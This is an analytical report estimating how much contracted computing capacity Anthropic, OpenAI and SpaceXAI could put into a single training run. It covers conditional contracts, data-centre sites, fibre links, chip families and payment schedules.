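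| OpenAI and SB Energy, Ohio | One campus | Not published | Nvidia; generations not fixed | First 800 megawatts in 2028 |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave, master agreement | Left to order forms | Left to order forms | Type set in order forms | Left to order forms |

Companies have good reasons to keep such details private, so a developer may have asked for a term that doesn't appear in public documents. OpenAI's order forms with CoreWeave, for example, may specify both a site and a network, but an outsider can't tell.

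The April 2026 agreement promises Anthropic "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, which could mean two gigawatts at one site or 100 megawatts at each of twenty sites. Both arrangements would serve customers equally well, but pretraining one model would be much easier at the single site.

Even when the total delivery is certain, the order in which sites receive racks affects how soon any one site is full. Anthropic's TPU racks will arrive in about 16 stages, each covering about 65 megawatts if the stages are equal. Anthropic could fill its largest Fluidstack site after seven stages, or about six months, if the building is ready. If it spread the same racks evenly over all five sites, each would have only about 90 megawatts by then.

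### Anthropic's five sites and OpenAI's campus

The Fluidstack sites vary considerably in size. For each site, Epoch AI lists the power of the computers it will hold and the developer sponsoring it.

| Site | Sponsor | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 |
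| Total | | 1,428 |

Lake Mariner, in New York State, and Abernathy, in Texas, are about 2,300 kilometres apart, too far to form a campus. A signal would need at least 11 milliseconds to travel between them. That delay would not prevent Anthropic from exchanging gradients once per step. The financing that Epoch AI describes covers buildings and TPU racks but not a network to join the sites, which Anthropic or a supplier could arrange separately.

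The cost of linking the sites with fibre would probably not be prohibitive. At the price Epoch AI used for burying fibre, about $53,000 per kilometre, 4,000 kilometres of new cable would cost around $210 million. That is 1.4% of the loans for the buildings, and renting existing fibre might be cheaper. Permits and construction time could be greater obstacles, especially if nobody has started.

OpenAI's Ohio campus avoids the problem of distance. According to Deutscher, the 10 gigawatts refer to new energy infrastructure, so the computers will probably receive less. If cooling and other equipment add the usual 20 to 50% to the computers' power use, 10 gigawatts would support 6.7 to 8.3 gigawatts of computers. SB Energy expects to bring the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity online in 2028 and to continue building through 2032.

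To compare the two, suppose a training run needs one gigawatt of computers for 100 days and all the sites use equally efficient chips.

| Capacity | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| Meridian Arc alone | 233 days |
| First 800 megawatts in Ohio | 125 days |
| All five Fluidstack sites, losing 30% of their speed to poor links | 100 days |
| All five Fluidstack sites, losing 5% | 74 days |

Even with bad links, the five sites together would finish training well before the largest one alone. Joining them would save time unless it cut their combined speed by 70% or more. Anthropic might still decide against it, because four sites would have to stop serving customers or running experiments. Reinforcement learning would be easier to divide among the sites. Meridian Arc could update the model while the other four, with 998 megawatts between them, generated attempts. This split would suit a run that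 spent about 70% of its computing on generation.

Ohio's first block is smaller than the five sites together but nearly twice the size of Meridian Arc, so the comparison for a run in early 2028 depends on whether Anthropic has joined its sites. The advantage from joining them may not last long. If SB Energy adds capacity at a steady rate until it reaches 6.7 to 8.3 gigawatts of computers after four years, the Ohio campus will pass the five sites' combined 1,428 megawatts within about five months of opening its first block. But large projects often run late, and SB Energy has not promised a steady rate.

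The Ohio campus could have more trouble with mixed chips. Nvidia is likely to release several generations of GPU between 2028 and 2032, and Jensen Huang has said OpenAI will be able to upgrade the site with each new one. Unless OpenAI replaces the older machines as it expands, the completed campus will contain chips of very different speeds. Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs should be more uniform, because all the racks will arrive within little more than a year.

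## From contracted capacity to one usable cluster

An analyst can combine the limits on contracts, delivery, exclusivity, chips and distance into a single count. The count starts with everything a developer has signed for and makes five deductions, in this order:

1. Remove contracts that depend on something that has not happened yet, such as a supplier finding a lender, and contracts that the supplier can end before the run would finish.
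2. Remove capacity that suppliers will not have delivered by the date of the run.
3. Remove machines that the developer cannot reserve for itself.
4. Keep only chips that can train one model together, which usually means one family.
5. Keep only sites with fast enough links between them.

The result is an upper limit on the size of the training run that the developer can count on being able to carry out. If there is no public information about one of the deductions, the analyst has to leave it out, so the limit may be far too high. The developer also has to decide how many machines to take away from customers and experiments, and it may well choose a smaller run.

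Suppose a developer has signed for 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt depends on a loan the supplier hasn't found, 1.5 gigawatts will arrive too late, and 0.3 gigawatts come from a shared pool. Of the remaining 2.2 gigawatts, 1.4 are GPUs split equally between two sites, and 0.8 are TPUs at a third. If a fast link joins the GPU sites, the largest cluster is 1.4 gigawatts of GPUs. Without the link, it is 0.8 gigawatts of TPUs, because each GPU site has only 0.7. An analyst therefore needs to look at the sites before settling on a chip family.

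Developers usually disclose contracts in dollars spread over many years, but a cluster's size is measured in gigawatts at a particular time. Dividing the payments due in a year by the annual price of a gigawatt gives a rough estimate of the capacity they buy.

### Why Anthropic's totals differ

Anthropic's first public prospectus left the total of its commitments blank, as Global Data Center Hub notes, so readers worked out their own. In late September, before the filing was public, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) had reported $518 billion. On October 26, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion. Forlini added $125 to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 to $567 billion. Two days later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026)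 put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

On November 2, Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, which Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It covers purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30. The October filing had listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, and about $245 billion of obligations signed later. These total $832 billion before subtracting any overlap, so at least $63 billion of the November total must come from something else, such as contracts that Anthropic signed or enlarged in October. According to Rijo, Google's minimum alone was $6.8 billion higher than in the filing a week earlier.

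Forlini's total is not directly comparable with the November one, because the $125 to $150 billion was Anthropic's estimate of what it would pay for future TPU capacity, and Anthropic leaves such estimates out of its commitments. By November 2, its estimate for all computing without a fixed price had reached $150 to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*. Adding that to the $895.4 billion in commitments would give more than $1 trillion.

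The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. Only $0.9 billion of the extra $5.5 billion falls due in the first twelve months.

Adding up the suppliers' filings instead would not solve the problem. Cape Fear Advisors found that a CoreWeave deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings.

### How much falls due, and when

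Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion, or 8% of the $900.9 billion, in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Payments would therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

Money is unlikely to be the limit in the first year. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, according to Nolan. That was about twice what it owed for the year, and it has since raised more through its stock-market listing.

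The conditional or terminable contracts, which Cape Fear Advisors and EconoTimes both put at $213.8 billion, make up 24% of the November 2 total. Some already look doubtful. On November 19, Patience, who follows the AI industry, reported that Lambda had missed a deadline for its data-centre lease, so Anthropic could end a contract worth $34.9 billion. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion with the neocloud Nscale, depends on financing that is not yet in place. Lenders have also become wary of neoclouds, and CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%. Nvidia has said it will be selective about supporting such companies, and its commitments will apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity.

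Conditional contracts hardly affect a run in 2027, because only $4.3 billion falls due under them by September of that year. They could determine the size of a run in 2029. If the other $209.5 billion all fell due by the end of 2030, Anthropic's payments from October 2027 would average about $117 billion a year, compared with $53 billion under its firm contracts alone. At the price in Oracle's contract with OpenAI, $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, $117 billion a year would pay for almost 9 gigawatts and $53 billion for about 4.

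The $213.8 billion is still a poor guide to what Anthropic might lose. It combines termination rights that a supplier can use with those that only Anthropic can use, which do not threaten its training run.

It also seems to leave out much of the risk from SpaceX. If both SpaceX agreements continued at $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay more than $12 billion from June to September 2027, which exceeds the $4.3 billion. Anthropic probably counted only the months before either company can leave, and treated those months as firm.

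### Anthropic's largest cluster in spring 2027

The payments due in the year to September 2027 best indicate capacity in the middle of that year, so this example uses a 100-day training run from mid-February to late May. SpaceX could take back some of its machines in early April, before the run ended, so an analyst should exclude them from the available capacity, along with the conditional contracts.

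Cape Fear Advisors put the payments under firm long-term contracts at about $45.8 billion for the year. Subtracting these and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments from the $69.8 billion then due leaves $19.7 billion, roughly what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if both agreements ended in the spring.

Anthropic seems to pay less for its long-term capacity than OpenAI pays Oracle. Forlini puts Anthropic's computing bill at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. An internal OpenAI memo, cited by Epoch AI, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the memo is right, the first-quarter bill works out to at most $9.4 billion per gigawatt-year. But a competitor wrote the memo, and newer chips will probably cost more per gigawatt. At $9.4 to $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, the firm payments buy 3.4 to 4.9 gigawatts.

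This conversion could give too high an estimate, because some payments may be for buildings that have no chips yet. It could also give too low an estimate, because Anthropic can use more capacity than its minimum payments cover.

Nothing public shows how many of these machines Anthropic gets from shared pools, so the count deducts nothing for them.

Counting only one type of chip reduces the total considerably. Sean calculates that the minimum payments, spread evenly over their terms, come to $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. That leaves $11.6 billion for Broadcom's TPU leases and for smaller suppliers. If that remainder and all the payments to Google went to TPUs, they would account for $28.1 billion a year, or 61% of the firm payments, which corresponds to 2.1 to 3.0 gigawatts.

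The even spread is a simplification. In the table of obligations that Cape Fear Advisors examined, payments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. The cloud companies may therefore receive less than their average in the first year, in which case leases would make up more of the total.

If Anthropic cannot link its sites, the TPUs are no longer its best choice. The largest of the five Fluidstack sites will hold 430 megawatts of TPUs. Google may have larger sites with TPUs for Anthropic, but neither company has published their sizes. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with 1,037 megawatts of Trainium chips, is the largest single site Anthropic is known to use.

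| Deduction | What remains |
|---|---|
| None: everything signed by November 10 | $900.9 billion |
| Conditional contracts and SpaceX | About $667 billion |
| Payments due after September 2027 | About $46 billion, or 3.4 to 4.9 gigawatts |
| Machines that Anthropic cannot reserve | No public figure, so no change |
| Chips other than TPUs | 2.1 to 3.0 gigawatts |
| Sites without fast links | 1.0 gigawatt, using Trainium at New Carlisle |

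The 1.0-gigawatt estimate is much more reliable than the one for linked sites because the machines at New Carlisle are already running and outsiders can see the buildings. The campus has also grown quickly, from about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 818,000 in later figures, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Anthropic's recent spending provides a partial check on the size of the whole fleet. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about $4.9 billion on long-term computing, enough for 1.5 to 2.1 gigawatts at the same prices. It also spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing. SpaceX originally charged $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, which use about 0.6 gigawatts, so at that price $5.0 billion a quarter would pay for about 0.8 gigawatts. Anthropic therefore probably used 2.2 to 2.9 gigawatts on average that quarter. At the same price, SpaceX's machines would total about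 1.5 gigawatts once fully delivered.

Including them, Anthropic would have 4.9 to 6.3 gigawatts in spring 2027. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The forecasts for Anthropic look a few months early but otherwise plausible.

### OpenAI and SpaceXAI

OpenAI publishes much less about its contracts, so most of the deductions are impossible. Its four contracts of known value total about $710 billion, but neither the payment schedules nor the amount that depends on conditions is public.

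OpenAI's capacity is easier to estimate. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If capacity grew steadily from 0.6 gigawatts at the start of the year, it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, so OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt-year, close to Oracle's price. At that price, the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend in 2026 would buy an average of about 3.8 gigawatts. This fits the forecast of 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, because capacity was growing throughout the year. OpenAI itself forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

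Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's 2025 fleet consisted of Nvidia GPUs, so removing other chip families would change little for that year. The newer contracts with Amazon and Google may have made the fleet more varied since.

The main missing figure is the size of OpenAI's largest site. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, for GPT-4.5 in 2024. OpenAI's whole fleet grew to about four times its size over the next year, so Goodyear's size cannot be used as an estimate for the largest site OpenAI uses today.

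Epoch AI has measured SpaceXAI's sites, but the company has rented out part of them. Colossus 2 holds 946 megawatts of computers. Anthropic's original contract included about 105,000 GPUs there, which would use about 250 megawatts and leave about 700 megawatts. Google's payments of $920 million a month would rent another 430 megawatts at the price Anthropic first paid. If all of Google's machines are at Colossus 2, about 270 megawatts are left for training Grok.

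Anthropic's October agreements could further reduce the computing power available to SpaceXAI. The 1.5 gigawatts they cover would be more than Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 had combined, so SpaceX must be planning to add machines, and SpaceXAI's share depends on how quickly it does. In May, SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, compared with 1.1 million in Epoch AI's later figures. If SpaceX takes machines back from Anthropic in the spring, the limit on SpaceXAI's computing power could rise, and Anthropic's total would fall.

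The table puts the three developers together. An empty cell means that there is no public figure to support an estimate.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commitments | $900.9 billion | About $710 billion in four contracts | |
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $70.7 billion | | |
| Conditional or terminable | About $213.8 billion | | |
| Power in use, end of 2025 | About 1.4 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | |
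| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | At least 1 million | About 1.7 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Forecast power, end of 2026 | 5 to 6 gigawatts | 5 to 6 gigawatts | |
| Largest measured site | New Carlisle, 1.04 gigawatts | | Colossus 2, 0.95 gigawatts |
| Upper limit on one run, sites not linked | 1.0 gigawatt | | 0.3 to 0.7 gigawatts |
| Upper limit on one run, sites linked | 2.1 to 3.0 gigawatts | 5 to 6 gigawatts | |

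OpenAI's limit for linked sites is about twice Anthropic's, but this does not show that OpenAI could carry out a training run twice as large. Anthropic's figure excludes SpaceX's machines and every chip family except TPUs. OpenAI's figure is the forecast for its whole fleet, because no public information supports subtracting any of it. If OpenAI published as much as Anthropic, its limit would almost certainly be lower.

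Linking its sites would change little for SpaceXAI while Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI reports that SpaceXAI also owns or uses smaller data centres in Portland and Georgia, but their sizes are not public.

### What Anthropic's cluster costs

Using the amortised cost and rental price from the earlier 100-day example, Anthropic's two possible clusters would cost:

| Cluster | Amortised cost | Rental price |
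|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1.04 gigawatts | $2.3 billion | $2.7 to $3.8 billion |
| Linked TPU sites, 2.1 to 3.0 gigawatts | $4.6 to $6.5 billion | $7.7 billion |

The estimate of the linked cluster's size came from Anthropic's payments, so the rental price is $28.1 billion a year whether the cluster has 2.1 or 3.0 gigawatts. At that rate, 100 days cost $7.7 billion.

The upper end of the size range is harder to believe. An owner that financed 3.0 gigawatts with loans at 6% would pay about $1.4 billion in interest over the 100 days, on top of $6.5 billion of amortised cost. That total of about $7.9 billion would exceed the $7.7 billion of rent, even without staff costs. Either Google and Broadcom can supply TPUs for less than the example assumes, or Anthropic's cluster would be nearer 2 gigawatts than 3.

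The $900.9 billion commitment is about 120 times the rent for the linked cluster and almost 400 times the amortised cost of using New Carlisle. Most of the difference arises because the commitments extend to 2045, while the training run lasts 100 days. The rent for the linked cluster is 11% of the $70.7 billion due in the first year. A developer can therefore have about $900 billion in commitments when its largest training run costs a few billion dollars.

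### Links, customers and late suppliers

The next table shows how Anthropic's limit changes under different assumptions. Every row leaves out SpaceX's machines.

| Assumption | Largest cluster |
|---|---|
| No links between sites | 1.0 gigawatt |
| All TPU sites linked | 2.1 to 3.0 gigawatts |
| All sites linked and all chip families usable together | 3.4 to 4.9 gigawatts |
| TPU sites linked; customers need 27% of the fleet | 2.1 to 3.0 gigawatts |
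| TPU sites linked; customers need half of the fleet | 1.0 to 1.7 gigawatts |
| TPU sites linked; leased capacity a year late | 1.2 to 1.8 gigawatts |

Linking the sites would make the most difference, doubling or tripling the size of Anthropic's largest cluster, although slow links could take away 5 to 30% of the extra speed. Combining chip families would add another 60%, but nobody has shown publicly that a frontier training run can mix TPUs and Trainium.

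The effect of giving customers first claim depends on whether Anthropic can serve them with machines outside the training cluster. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for about 27% of its computing bill. If the same share applied in spring 2027, serving them would take 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of a fleet that still included SpaceX's capacity. If Anthropic then lost that capacity, its remaining non-TPU chips, with 1.3 to 1.9 gigawatts, could just about serve customers, leaving the TPUs free for training.

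A more demanding assumption, based on how OpenAI divided its computing in 2025, is that half the capacity serves customers. That would take 2.4 to 3.2 gigawatts, and Anthropic would have to take more than a gigawatt out of the TPU cluster. At the lower end of that range, it would do about as well by training at New Carlisle and serving customers with the TPUs.

Some evidence suggests that customers would use more capacity if they could get it. Patience cites a November survey by the research company Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These limits include the allowances in customers' subscription plans, so not all of them result from a shortage of chips. Even so, the survey suggests that a long training run on most of the fleet would cost Anthropic a good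 deal of revenue.

Late delivery would hurt the linked cluster most, because much of it does not exist yet. If Broadcom's leases and the smaller suppliers' machines arrived a year late, only Google's $16.5 billion of capacity would remain, and the limit would fall by about 40%. A delay at Microsoft would not affect the TPU cluster. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic can cancel any part of its order that Microsoft has not delivered. Cancelling would save money, but Anthropic would then have to find other machines for the customers it had planned to serve there.

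Amazon has already delivered the 1.0 gigawatt at New Carlisle, so no delay would reduce it. OpenAI's Ohio campus could still be delayed. If its first 800 megawatts arrived in 2029 instead of 2028, they would contribute nothing to a training run in 2028, although the 20-year lease would appear in every list of OpenAI's commitments.
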